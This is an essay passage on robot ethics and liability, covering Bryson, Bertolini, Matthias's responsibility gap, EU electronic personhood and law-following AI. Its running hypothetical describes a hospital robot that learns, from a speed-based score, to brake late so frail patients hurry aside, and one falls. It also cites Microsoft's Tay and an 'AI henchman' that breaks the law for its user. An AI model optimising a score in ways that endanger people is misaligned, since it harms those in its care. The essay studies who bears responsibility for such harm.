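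The method resembles the one safety engineers use for hazards such as crushing or burning. The 2016 edition covers, in turn, ethical risk assessment, protective measures and design recommendations, verification and validation, and information for the user. Suppose the hospital robot has large eyes and a friendly voice. Its designers might list the hazard that a patient with dementia will mistake it for a nurse, tell it about chest pain and assume that help is coming. They would estimate how likely and how harmful this is, then perhaps replace the voice with a chime. Next they would check with patients whether the mistake still happens, and warn the hospital about any remaining risk.

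BSI's 2023 revision was modest, updating one table and two clauses to help users identify ethical risks and making editorial corrections. The standard is still guidance, mainly for designers and managers, and a company can ignore it. Teams that follow it still need judgement, because they can measure how hard a robot arm presses on a hand but must decide for themselves how much deception of a lonely patient is acceptable.

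### Bryson on machines that people owe nothing

The principles explain how to treat robots as artefacts, but only partly why. Bryson's argument goes back to her doctoral research at MIT, where she worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all. In *How do we regulate robo-morality?*, an interview with Weng (2016), she recalls being astonished that people thought they had moral obligations to some motors welded together in the shape of a human. At first she thought they didn't know enough about AI, but she later decided that they were confused about where ethical obligations come from.

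Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, which can be responsible for what it does, from a moral patient, to which others can owe something. Bryson, in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, argues that societies must decide whether an AI system should count as either, because they construct both their machines and their ethical systems. She thinks they should decide that it counts as neither, and concludes that people are obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations.

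One of Bryson's reasons is that people buy and own robots. Owning persons is wrong, so manufacturers must not make robots that are psychologically or morally persons. She wants designers to prevent the problem from arising, and isn't claiming that some robots are already persons whom the law should demote. Designers should, for instance, keep remote backups of a robot's software so that no robot is irreplaceable, and they should not build robots that suffer. In her essay on the principles, she allows that building such robots might be feasible, and compares it to putting faulty brakes on a car. In *Artificial consciousness, emotions, dreaming and ethics*, she considers it probably impossible but still thinks people shouldn't do it.

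Another reason to treat robots as artefacts is that blaming them would give people an excuse. It is already difficult to divide responsibility for a military attack between soldiers, their commanders and the government, and all of them could blame the weapon if it could be guilty too. Bryson therefore calls giving AI an ethical status of its own a moral hazard, meaning something likely to make people do wrong. She also thinks that a robot would make an incoherent legal person. Human punishment works through suffering, which a designer could remove from a well-designed machine, and AI doesn't come in separate units that a court or tax office could count. She has not changed her mind as AI has advanced. In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, Bryson (2026) describes hard-to-replicate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI products, as corporate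 infrastructure.

### Winfield on personhood and regulation

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol who also helped to write the principles, opposes legal personality on more practical grounds. When a committee of the European Parliament raised the idea of electronic personality for robots, he responded in Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) that personhood is "the solution to a problem that doesn't exist". Winfield denies that robots cause harm for which no human is responsible, and observes that the committee's own draft code of conduct names humans as the responsible agents. He makes a strong case about who ought to be responsible, but says less about whether an injured person could identify them and prove the case.

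Winfield regards robots as artefacts but wants more than the existing rules. He calls for safety certification for drones, driverless cars and care robots, and for tools to trace and explain what a robot did. His model is the airliner, which is very safe because regulators certify it strictly and investigators study every accident, as well as because engineers design it well. Aviation regulators achieved this safety while treating the aircraft as a machine with no responsibility of its own.

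He also doubts that engineers can solve the problem by building ethics into the robot, as Asimov imagined. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, which he wrote with Dieter Vanderelst, concludes that built-in ethics cannot replace human responsibility, because an unscrupulous designer can use the same abilities that let a robot behave well to make it behave badly.

### Bertolini on goals and classes of robot

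In *Robots as Products* (2013), the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini considers in more detail what would make a robot something other than a product. A machine with "strong" autonomy, the philosophers' sense of the word, would set its own goals, whereas one with "weak" autonomy, the engineers' sense, may choose how to do a task that someone else has set. He compares the weakly autonomous machine to a person who signs contracts on a client's behalf. That person may have considerable freedom in choosing a contract, but the contract binds the client, because the client set the goal. Since all existing robots serve human goals in this way, Bertolini concludes that they are products.

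Some lawyers prefer to compare robots to animals, whose keepers are often liable for the damage the animals do. Bertolini thinks the comparison is misleading, because a dog that chases a cat and trips up its owner is following instinct against its training, while a robot that makes a bad turn has either made an error in carrying out its program or taken an option the program allowed.

He accepts that a strongly autonomous robot would no longer be an object and that the law would have to recognise it as a subject. But he thinks people should not build one, because it could come to dominate them. If its makers prevented this by programming it to always act morally from a human point of view, it would be a tool again.

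Bertolini also thinks that "robot" is too vague a term to be the basis of a single set of rules, and that legislators should deal with one class of application at a time. His examples show how much the classes differ:

- People use a robotic hand in countless situations, from shopping to driving, and relatively few people need one. Strict liability could make it too risky to produce, so there is a case for a special compensation scheme, which disability rights also support.
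- A driverless car has one specific task and a huge potential market. The law could make the owner buy insurance and compensate victims, and perhaps let the owner recover the money from the manufacturer.
- A robot vacuum cleaner needs no special rules.

The case for special treatment is perhaps strongest for the robotic hand, even though it is neither autonomous nor able to learn. Bertolini classifies machines much more by who uses them, for what purpose, and what could go wrong than by how intelligent they are.

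Bertolini's study for the European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), applies the same reasoning to AI, a label that covers both language models and industrial robots. He predicts that legislators will go back to regulating medicine, traffic and financial markets, taking into account how people use AI in each. He admits that writing many separate laws costs more and takes longer, and he would accept the AI Act's "high-risk" category as another way to limit the scope of new liability rules. He regards legal personality for robots as a technical device, like the personality of a company, to be judged only by its usefulness, so he disagrees with those who call it a philosophical mistake. He thinks other devices are better for compensating victims.

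Bertolini classes robots as products but argues in the 2025 study that even the EU's revised product liability rules are insufficient for AI. Bertolini wants a single operator to be liable for harm from high-risk systems, whether or not anyone was at fault.

### A fact or a design choice?

People who call robots artefacts are usually both describing them and saying how people should build and treat them. Winfield does both when he writes that robots "are and should remain, artefacts". If "artefact" meant only a thing that people made for a purpose, "should remain" would be redundant, because nothing can change how a robot came into being. He evidently also means that robots should remain things that people own and are responsible for.

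Bryson distinguishes more clearly between the claim that robots are artefacts and the claim that they should be governed as such. She calls it incontrovertible that people create AI, which is "definitionally an artefact". Even if AI changed what it means to be a machine, its makers could still follow the fourth principle by being open about its new nature. No advance in robotics could refute a claim that is true by definition, but that also limits what the claim can support. A robot that could suffer would still be an artefact, so Bryson's objection to building one rests on her view about what people ought to make, and a company could act against that view.

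If a company did, the law would presumably class the result as a product, and somebody would own it. A reader of Bryson's essay raised a similar worry about robots that might want freedom. Bryson replied that people were unlikely to create artefacts so human, but that if they did, the artefacts would be owned, which would be unethical. This is a good reason to forbid such robots, but it doesn't settle what people should do with one that already exists.

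Bertolini's description is easier to test. He calls robots products because they pursue goals that humans set, so a robot with its own goals would be a counterexample. He also says that nobody should build such a robot. Both he and Bryson therefore need regulators or manufacturers to keep robots within the category, because the definition alone can't.

### Robots that learn after sale

The UK group considered robots that learn. In their commentary on the second principle, Boden and colleagues say that designers sometimes have to think ahead because a robot may adapt its behaviour. They add that users may make a robot do things its designers didn't foresee, and that an owner may have to supervise the user, as when a parent buys a robot for a child. They hold that one or more humans are always responsible, and leave it to existing legal rules, perhaps with some clarification, to decide how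 these people share liability.

Bertolini thinks that most learning belongs to the design phase. Nobody sells a guide dog before it has finished its training, and a manufacturer should likewise not sell a robot until it can do its job at least as safely as the non-robotic alternative. If the robot keeps learning after the sale, the manufacturer has chosen to let it, and should do so only with adequate safeguards.

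Bertolini tests this on an example from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, who believes that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. A lift learns the traffic patterns of an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. Bertolini would hold the manufacturer liable because, although it could not have predicted this particular delay, it could easily have foreseen that a conference might distort the traffic for a few days and that somebody might need to override the program. He considers a risk unforeseeable only if existing knowledge gives no hint of it or if it comes from a very remote use.

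This is convincing for the lift, because a lift that learns still does the same job, and its manufacturer can list most of the ways it might go wrong. It is less convincing for a household robot that its owner can teach almost any task. Bertolini himself writes that "different considerations" should apply to a robot that modifies itself to perform tasks other than those its makers conceived. He eventually answers that even a robot that modifies itself after the sale is using an ability its maker gave it. That is a good reason to hold the maker responsible for selling the robot, but it doesn't show that the maker could have foreseen the harm. Bertolini also advises manufacturers of driverless cars that if they can't make a machine safe enough with a given degree of freedom, they shouldn't give it that freedom, and this would apply here too. So for the most adaptable robots, the artefact view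 keeps people in control only if someone makes manufacturers follow that advice.

### Users who become attached

Bryson sees the bonds people form with robots as a reason to insist that robots are artefacts, not as evidence that they are something more. She worries about owners who over-invest in a machine, for example by hiring a house-sitter so that the robot won't be lonely. She also worries that children who spend most of their time with "friends" they own may not learn how to be an equal partner to a spouse or colleague.

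Some roboticists object to the transparency principle because they think a companion robot has to deceive people to make them less lonely. Bryson replies that experiments could test this. She doubts that deception is necessary, because people become emotionally engaged with fictional characters and with objects that obviously can't think. If experiments showed that it was necessary, people could debate whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

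Her reply is persuasive, but it also suggests that transparency will do less than she hopes to prevent over-investment. If readers can cry over a character they know is invented, a widower can grow attached to a robot he knows is a machine. The people who felt obliged to the robot at MIT could presumably see that it didn't work. Telling users the truth protects them from deception and probably makes it harder to sell them remedies for the robot's imaginary needs, but it may not weaken their attachment. Designers would have to treat attachment as a separate hazard, as the method of BS 8611 allows. They might decide, for example, that a companion robot shouldn't plead with its owner when he tries to switch it off.

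## The case that advanced robots no longer fit the category of tool

People who govern robots as artefacts assume that someone can be held responsible for what each robot does. Their critics agree that people build robots on purpose, but doubt that this is enough to identify who should be held responsible once a machine has taken over a person's job or, after leaving the factory, has changed the rules it follows.

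### The instrumental theory of technology

According to the instrumental theory of technology, every technology is a means to human ends and has no purposes of its own. On this view, corkscrews, airliners and robots differ only in complexity, and when one of them does harm, responsibility always lies with whoever designed it badly or used it wrongly.

In *Mind the gap*, Gunkel (2017) claims that ethics and law both take this theory for granted. In ethics, he cites Deborah Johnson, whose textbook set the agenda for computer ethics. She wrote that computer systems will always be products of human decisions, however independently they come to behave. In law, he points to the usual questions after a robot does harm: whether the producer designed it defectively, whether the operator was at fault, and whether the authorities should have allowed it. Each is about a person or an institution. The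 theory also comes with a warning, much like Bryson's, that blaming machines gives people an excuse.

Gunkel thinks the theory works for lawnmowers and telephones, but he describes three kinds of machine that don't fit it easily.

### A driver, a Go player and a family robot

The self-driving car is hard to reconcile with the theory because it replaces a worker rather than a tool. Gunkel takes this distinction from Karl Marx, who held that a machine does with its tools what a worker used to do with similar ones. The vehicle is much the same as before, but it has no human driver. In February 2016, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google that it would interpret "driver" to mean the company's self-driving system, because no occupant could drive the car. The hospital robot similarly replaces the porter more than the trolley.

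This removes one of the people who used to be responsible for a journey, but the manufacturer and the owner remain. The agency also fit a new machine into an old rule by reinterpreting one word, which didn't make the software liable for anything.

Learning systems are harder to classify as tools. Gunkel discusses two programs that learn as some robots do, though they have no bodies and so are not robots themselves. AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol after training on human games and on games against itself. One of its creators said its moves were "out of our hands". Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people it talked to online, was posting bigoted messages within a day of its release in 2016. Microsoft first blamed users who had set out to corrupt it, and later apologised for not anticipating them.

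Gunkel finds Microsoft's apology unsatisfying because the company took responsibility for its lack of foresight but not for Tay's messages. But people would normally blame a company for a lack of foresight if it let a program imitate strangers on the internet. Microsoft also took Tay offline, so it never lost the power to stop the program. Gunkel also acknowledges that AlphaGo could not explain its own moves, so its programmers and other observers had to.

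Gunkel's last example is Jibo, a talking household robot. A promotional video from 2014 showed a car, a house and a toothbrush, then a family photograph, and placed Jibo "somewhere in between". Gunkel thinks this is accurate, because people don't treat such robots as mere objects even when they know what the robots are. He cites an experiment in which researchers recorded people's brain activity and found signs of empathy with a robot that seemed to be in pain. But an advertisement is weak evidence of what a product is, and the experiment is better evidence about people than about robots. It is relevant to how owners will treat Jibo, but not to whether anyone can control it.

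### Keeping the theory anyway

Gunkel weighs three responses. The first is to keep treating robots as instruments, which he calls "instrumentalism 2.0" and associates with Bryson. The second, machine ethics, is to look for some form of moral agency in the machine itself. The third, hybrid responsibility, is to spread responsibility across people and machines. He maps these options without choosing between them.

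He grants that instrumentalism is clear and fits existing law, but he sees two drawbacks. It creates a class of mechanical servants, which he calls "slavery 2.0". It might also hold back innovation, because developers who had to answer for everything a learning machine did would be more cautious about releasing one. Microsoft's lawyers, for example, might have hesitated to release Tay. He concedes that this caution could be a good thing, as it is with medicines.

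The point about caution counts against the sceptical argument. If liability would have made Microsoft hesitate, then a rule that treats Tay as a tool does influence what people build and release. A critic can object that this influence is too strong, but can't also claim that such rules have no effect on learning machines.

### How a responsibility gap arises

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of the argument about learning machines. He begins with ordinary machines, whose operating manuals determine who is responsible. The manual describes what the machine will do, so a person who follows it can control the machine and is responsible for the result. If the machine does not behave as described, the manufacturer is responsible. The same applies to a candle, although its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down his house with a properly working candle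 is responsible, but if the candle explodes, its maker is.

Learning upsets this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a robot pet that learns to gallop because this saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Something similar could happen with the hospital robot if its software scores each trip by how long it takes. Over some months, the robot might learn to brake as late as its limits allow, because people then step aside sooner. It would still obey its speed limit, keep its safety distance and stop for anyone who stayed put. But a man on crutches might hurry out of its way, fall and break his hip.

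Matthias's argument that nobody is responsible for such a fall has three steps, and other philosophers have challenged each of them.

### Does responsibility require control?

The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they could control, which means they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose among several actions. Matthias imagines a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. The signal takes 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society shares the cost, for instance through taxes or insurance. The technician at the hospital is in a similar position if the robot is where it should be and nothing on the screen looks wrong.

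Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects this principle for one kind of responsibility, the duty to answer to the victim. He uses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to dismiss this as bad luck. Kiener thinks the parents have a right to hear from the driver what happened and what care he took. In his view, people owe such an answer whenever they cause a harm they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did everything they should have done. They can still avoid blame by showing they were careful.

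On this account, the engineers who wrote the robot's scoring rule, the testers who approved it and the manager who assigned the robot to evening rounds might all owe the injured man an answer. Kiener therefore sees an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap, and thinks the difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people.

Matthias can't easily dismiss this, because he counts the duty to explain oneself as one of the two things people mean by responsibility. The other is being a fair target for reactions such as resentment or praise. Kiener's account doesn't close the gap in this second sense, since the man could receive several honest explanations and still have nobody to resent.

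### What the makers still determine

Matthias argues next that the makers of a learning machine don't determine its behaviour. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct every error. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so its makers can only test it from outside. With reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and keeps those that score well, even the tests go out of date because the system continues to change while it works. It also has to make mistakes to improve, so its makers must permit errors. They hand over part of their control to the machine's surroundings, as when the hospital's patients, in a sense, taught the robot to brake late by stepping aside.

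He doesn't think people can avoid the problem by giving up such machines or by watching them. He argues that a system running sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower must keep adapting, and that it works too fast for a human to supervise. Hospitals have more choice, because they can buy a delivery robot that follows a fixed map and accept slower rounds.

Makers can't predict the particular event, but they are much better able to predict the type of event. Nobody could have known that this man would fall on this evening, but engineers who reward a robot for speed in a corridor full of patients can expect it to find ways of being quick that are bad for patients. Matthias accepts that makers can make statistical predictions, such as that 97% of lifts will run within 1% of their best performance, but sets these aside because they don't guarantee that a given lift will make no errors. That is a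 lot to ask, since manufacturers of brakes and medicines can't guarantee it either, and people still hold them responsible for an excessive failure rate.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, draws a much sharper break between maker and machine. He believes a responsibility gap arises only if a robot is autonomous in a strict sense resembling free will, so that its makers have no say in what it decides. He compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose cartoon bullets might choose their own direction. It would be hard to blame the makers of such a robot for a particular decision, but Champagne says nobody has built one yet. The hospital robot is autonomous only in the engineers' sense, and it brakes late because of a scoring rule that somebody wrote.

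### Who could have prevented the fall?

The technician gave no command, and the hospital ran the robot according to the manual. The manufacturer chose a suitable learning method, implemented it correctly and couldn't know what the robot would learn in this corridor. Matthias concludes that in such cases none of the parties usually held responsible had enough control to be justly blamed.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, replies that people can go on treating such robots as instruments. He grants that a robot may be a simple agent that represents its surroundings and pursues goals, but so is a police dog, and people know who is responsible for it. Its trainer must prepare it properly for the job and warn users of the risks, and its handler must keep it from harming bystanders. Köhler sees no moral difference between using a dog and using an unpredictable machine if each has a 5% chance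 of injuring a bystander. He thinks robot makers should face stricter duties than dog trainers because they have more control over what they produce.

Sven Nyholm suggested in 2018 that a person who supervises a robot acts together with it, like an adult who robs a bank with a child and lets the child do most of the work. Köhler objects that acting together requires a shared intention, which a self-driving car doesn't need in order to take its passenger home. Both philosophers hold the human responsible, so this part of the dispute would make little difference to the man with the broken hip.

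Köhler cares more about whether putting an unpredictable robot in the corridor was itself a controlled and blameworthy act. He distinguishes two situations. If nobody can tell what a robot will do and it could hurt someone, deploying it is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the harm. If its makers have tested it and it behaves reliably, but they can't rule out an injury, they are in the same position as anyone who uses a risky instrument. They are to blame if the risk was too high or they took too little care. Otherwise, the harm is an accident. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* summarises Johannes Himmelreich's similar argument that a military commander may not control a particular harm that an autonomous weapon causes, but still controls the risk of that harm.

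Matthias partly anticipated this reply in a footnote. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without a proper warning, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that there might have been no safer alternative. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is a different point. Nobody controlled the manoeuvre that made the man fall. But the manufacturer chose to reward speed around frail people, and unless it had checked how they would react, it took a risk with them. People judge a builder who throws bricks off a scaffold without looking by the risk he takes, not by whether he could steer the bricks. Köhler's reply therefore seems right for most of the cases that worry Matthias, but it doesn't resolve those in which everyone was careful and someone still got hurt.

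### Harm without a culprit

Scholars also disagree about whether these remaining cases are a problem. Peter Königs accepts that robots may cause harm for which nobody is responsible, but thinks people needn't worry much about it. Champagne considers this contradictory, like a calamity that doesn't bother anyone. Champagne's objection works only if "gap" already implies that something that ought to be there is missing. If it means only a harm for which nobody is responsible, as with the vehicle on Mars, a gap can exist without being a problem.

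Champagne has a better argument about incentives. Blame deters people from causing harm, so if robots caused more and more harm for which nobody took the blame, people would have less reason to be careful. Königs replies that careless manufacturers remain blameworthy however autonomous their robots are. This is true, but somebody also has to discover their carelessness, which is harder when the robot has learned the dangerous behaviour by itself.

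Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed another way to deal with the remaining cases, which is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. For example, before the hospital robot's first round, the head of the company that made it could publicly agree to take the blame for whatever it does. Blaming her for something she couldn't control would then be less unjust, because she could have refused. Before agreeing, she might also use the control she does have to set stricter limits on what the robot can learn. Champagne expects companies to put safety first, or severely limit their use of AI, only if they publicly accept real consequences beforehand.

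This proposal is weak because it is voluntary, and a manufacturer that expects trouble has good reason to refuse. Legislators can remove the choice by making someone pay whether or not they were at fault, although this settles who pays, not who is to blame. Robert Sparrow would go further with another rule for people, a ban on autonomous weapons, because he thinks nobody could justly be blamed for what such weapons do.

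### Why the two sides talk past each other

Oimann and Tollon trace the stalemate to an older disagreement about responsibility. Some philosophers think that facts about a person, such as whether she had control, determine whether others may hold her responsible. Others, influenced by Peter Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment*, think that people's practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. In the literature they reviewed, everyone who believed in a responsibility gap started from facts such as control. Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh, who start from practices, see no gap, because practices can adapt to new machines. The two groups rarely engage with each other's work because they disagree about what would be missing if there were a gap.

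If practices settle who is responsible, as one approach holds, it is hard to explain why robots aren't. Oimann and Tollon cite psychological studies in which people were willing to blame robots, but few philosophers want to say that robots are responsible.

This diagnosis doesn't explain the dispute between Matthias and Köhler, who both start from facts such as control. They disagree about whether a person must control the harmful act, or only the risk of it, to be responsible. "Responsibility" also has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps and identify the one Matthias described as a gap in culpability. The injured man may want someone to blame, but he may also want an explanation or an assurance that the robot won't do it again, which the hospital could give him without finding a culprit.

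Matthias later tried to close the gap by proposing, in *From coder to creator* (2009), criteria under which a machine could be responsible in a purely legal sense. According to The Irish Times (2023), he now says that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. This complaint is about how well the law binds the powerful, and it would be just as serious if every robot were a simple tool.

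### Is full control over a humanlike robot a good aim?

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, questions whether more human control is better when robots resemble people. Regulators and their critics mostly assume that it is. He begins with Elon Musk's 2021 presentation of the Tesla Bot, a humanoid robot that Musk said would be friendly, weak enough to overpower and slow enough to outrun. Nyholm accepts that leaving such a robot uncontrolled may be unsafe. But wanting complete control over another person is wrong, and he argues that wanting it over a machine that looks and acts like a person can symbolise this wrong. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so he isn't claiming that the robot would suffer an injustice.

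The result is a dilemma, since losing control of a humanoid robot may be dangerous and keeping control of it may be morally doubtful. Nyholm proposes avoiding the human form unless there is a strong reason for it, as there may be with Kaspar, a robot that therapists use with autistic children. He prefers machines that people can regard as extensions of their own agency. A hospital that controls such a machine exercises a kind of self-control, which he thinks may be good in itself.

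Lack of control is the more serious side of the dilemma. A humanoid carer that nobody can stop might injure a patient. Complete control over one might, in Nyholm's view, symbolise something deeply wrong, but it would not injure anyone. His argument is a reason to hesitate before making a carer look human, but a poor reason to leave out the stop button. It doesn't apply to the delivery robot if that robot doesn't look human.

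Nyholm's analysis of control is more useful for the delivery robot. He divides control into five aspects, which are whether a thing does what a person wants and whether that person understands it, can monitor it, can intervene, and can change or stop it. Different people may have different aspects of control, each only in some circumstances. Before the fall in the corridor, the manufacturer had set the robot's goals, the technician could watch it and intervene, and the hospital could withdraw it, but nobody fully understood what it had learned. Matthias claims that nobody had enough control, but they may have had enough together even if none of them did alone. If so, the remedy is to make them share what they know, for example by having the hospital report near misses to the engineers.

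### Rules that leave out ethics

Iphofen and Kritikos, a research-ethics consultant and a policy analyst at the European Parliament, argued in 2019 that policies and regulations will fail if they ignore the ethics of robotics. They thought policy should either ensure "ethics by design" or prevent robots from becoming autonomous moral agents.

A narrow rule might miss the problem with the late-braking robot. An inspector who checked only its speed, distance and stopping would pass it, even though it has learned to make frail people hurry. The inspector would be more likely to notice if the check also covered how a robot ought to treat patients. But this is an argument about what the rules should contain. A legislator who accepted it could require manufacturers to assess such effects, much as BS 8611 already advises, and would still be regulating a product.

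### What the critics establish

Gunkel supports premise 1 of the sceptical argument, that guidelines and laws treat machines as artefacts. He and Matthias both support premise 2, that advanced robots act in ways their makers neither direct nor foresee. Kiener and Köhler largely grant premise 2, though Köhler adds that makers can often foresee the risk. Champagne supports an extreme version of it, for robots that don't exist yet. Nyholm agrees that some AI is hard to understand and control, but he mainly argues about whether full control is desirable, which isn't one of the premises.

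Premise 3, that rules for tools cannot govern what is no longer a mere tool, remains unproved. Gunkel supports half of it by arguing that some machines are more than tools, which Köhler denies. Iphofen and Kritikos support a narrower claim about rules that ignore ethics. Matthias shows at most that traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover every harm, and he asks for new legislation. Legislators could forbid robots to learn late braking around patients even if they hadn't yet decided whom to blame for a fall. The responsibility gap would threaten such a rule mainly if manufacturers could break it without answering for the result. None of these authors argues for step 5, that we must rely on developers' consciences instead.

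## Proposals to give machines legal duties or legal personality

If a robot injures someone and no person had enough control to deserve the blame, the law could make the robot itself liable. In its non-binding resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament suggested exploring this option and asked the European Commission to propose a directive on robots and liability.

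The Parliament wrote that the more autonomy robots have, "the less they can be considered to be simple tools" in the hands of their manufacturers, owners and users. It doubted that ordinary liability rules would always identify someone who had to pay, and asked whether robots needed their own legal category. The Parliament's claim is narrower than premise 3 of the sceptical argument, that rules for tools cannot govern something that is no longer a mere tool. The Parliament was mainly worried about compensation, and in the same resolution it said it was essential that people control intelligent machines at all times.

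### Electronic persons, a register and compulsory insurance

The boldest option on the Parliament's list was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, with a duty to make good any damage they caused. For now, the Parliament insisted that a human be responsible.

The Parliament also changed its position on how a robot's autonomy should affect human liability. *Law-abiding robots?* (2016), by Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford, quotes an earlier draft in which other people's responsibility shrank as the robot's autonomy or ability to learn increased. Under that draft, a manufacturer could have owed less because it let its robot learn more. In the adopted version, greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer. The Parliament didn't explain who the trainer is when a robot picks up a habit by itself. For example,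 a hospital robot might learn to brake late because patients step aside.

The Parliament's other proposals didn't depend on electronic personality. Some categories of advanced robot would go on an EU-wide register. Producers or owners would have to buy insurance, as car owners do, but the policy would cover everyone in the chain who might be responsible. A fund would pay for damage by uninsured robots. Anyone could use a robot's registration number to look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for damage to property. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a fund might get limited liability in return.

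An annex contains a voluntary code of conduct for engineers, a code for research ethics committees, and model licences for designers and users. Under these rules, engineers should make a robot's actions reversible where possible. Designers should include kill switches and make the robot's decisions traceable. Users may not turn a robot into a weapon. The annex names no authority that could withdraw a licence from someone who ignored it, so the licences are really ethics guidelines.

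Little of this became law in the form the Parliament proposed. Bertolini and Episcopo (2022), in *Robots and AI as Legal Subjects?*, report that electronic personality never gained momentum and that later EU initiatives left it out. By October 2020, the Parliament seemed to reject legal personality for robots. The Machinery Regulation creates neither a public register of robots nor compulsory insurance. Victims can identify the manufacturer from the name and address on the machine, as a register would partly have allowed, but they can't learn from these whether there is money to pay a claim. No binding law directly replaces the codes, although from January 2027 the Machinery Regulation will require two things that were in the designers' licence, a way to stop the machine and records of its safety decisions.

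The kill switch and reversible actions would help people supervise a robot. Insurance would take effect earlier, by helping to set the terms on which people use robots. An insurer could charge more for a robot that hurries patients, or refuse to cover it. Sandberg thinks insurance may encourage safety better than a compensation fund, but he warns that the scheme would hand much of the responsibility to insurers, who already struggle to insure against cyberattacks.

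### What personality does for a company and would do for a robot

Companies are the usual model for electronic persons. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Local News Matters explains that people can pool their assets in a corporation and limit their liability to its customers and others who deal with it. If the company can't pay its debts, creditors usually can't take the shareholders' homes.

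Legal personality does not require a mind. Companies have it, and New Zealand has given it to a river, the Whanganui. It can also be granted in part, so a legislature could let a robot own money and be sued without letting it vote or marry.

Suppose the hospital robot were an electronic person with €50,000 in its own fund, and the man who broke his hip while hurrying out of its way had a claim for €200,000. He would know whom to sue, and he might not have to prove which engineer or manager had been careless. But the robot could pay him only €50,000. He could recover the rest only if the law also let him sue the manufacturer or the hospital. If the law treated the robot like a company and its makers like shareholders, he couldn't recover the rest, and the people who rewarded the robot for speed could lose no more than the €50,000 in its fund.

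Legislators could require a larger fund or keep the manufacturer liable for any damages the fund does not cover. Either measure would protect the victim without requiring the robot to be a legal person.

Legal personality would not help anyone steer, watch or stop the robot. It might weaken people's power to set terms, because a manufacturer with a small, fixed liability has less reason to make the robot safer. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) points out that the law deters companies through the people in them, who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A robot with a bank account has no such people. A fine would change its behaviour only if someone had designed it to avoid losing money, or if the people behind it had to top up the account.

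### Opponents and a narrower version

Bryson developed her objections to electronic personality in 2017 with the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. They warned of a mismatch between responsibility and resources. Some artificial persons in the past had no money to meet their liabilities, and others had money but could not be held to account. A manufacturer could exploit electronic personality by keeping the profits and leaving the liabilities with the robot. Someone harmed by the robot might then have a good claim but no way to collect compensation. The rest of society would have gained little, because no existing robot has a strong moral claim to be a person.

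In her 2026 blog post, Bryson adds that anything a manufacturer can copy quickly would become "just a vector of power for capital" if people gave it responsibility. A company that builds ten thousand robots could create ten thousand separate debtors, each with its own small fund. If robots also had political rights, the company could create voters too. AI Frontiers also warns about copies but says the severity of the problem depends on which rights a legislature grants. That seems right about voting, which a legislature can withhold, but it is less reassuring about debts, because limited liability is one of the main reasons a company would want its robots to be legal persons.

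Bertolini and Episcopo defend a much narrower version. They deny that today's robots are advanced enough to require the law to recognise them as subjects, but accept that recognition might be useful for particular classes of robot. In their view, a legislature might use personality to keep certain assets separate, to tax an activity differently, or to shield people from the consequences of what the robot does. One can imagine a case for recognising the robotic hand in Bertolini's example, but it is hard to see one for a delivery robot whose manufacturer can buy insurance.

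Yueh-Hsuan Weng, a robot-law scholar whose views Sandberg reports, has suggested a "third existence" between persons and things, with partial rights and obligations. Bertolini and Episcopo reject a third category because they think an entity either can hold rights or can't. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a robot with two rights and one duty would be a third existence for Weng and a very limited legal subject for Bertolini and Episcopo. Lawyers would still have to decide which rights and duties it had in both cases.

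### Law-following AI

Electronic personality deals mostly with harm that has already happened. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want machines that refuse to break the law in the first place. They define AI agents as software that can do anything a person can do at a computer, as competently as a human expert. They argue that such an agent should be loyal to its user, but only within the law, unlike an "AI henchman", which breaks the law for its user whenever it expects to get away with it.

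O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", attributing actions to the agent itself and imposing duties on it without necessarily giving it any rights. They argue that rights and duties are separable, since children have rights with fewer duties than adults. They acknowledge that the main historical example of duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They also admit that people might eventually be tempted to give rights to agents that had become important in society.

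O'Keefe and colleagues argue that if a knife could tell that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. This is their reply to the objection, which someone who regards machines as artefacts might raise, that nobody imposes duties on a knife. They also argue that courts, which already infer people's intentions from outward evidence, could treat an agent's intention as a disposition to pursue some end. This is their practical answer to the objection that a machine can't intend anything.

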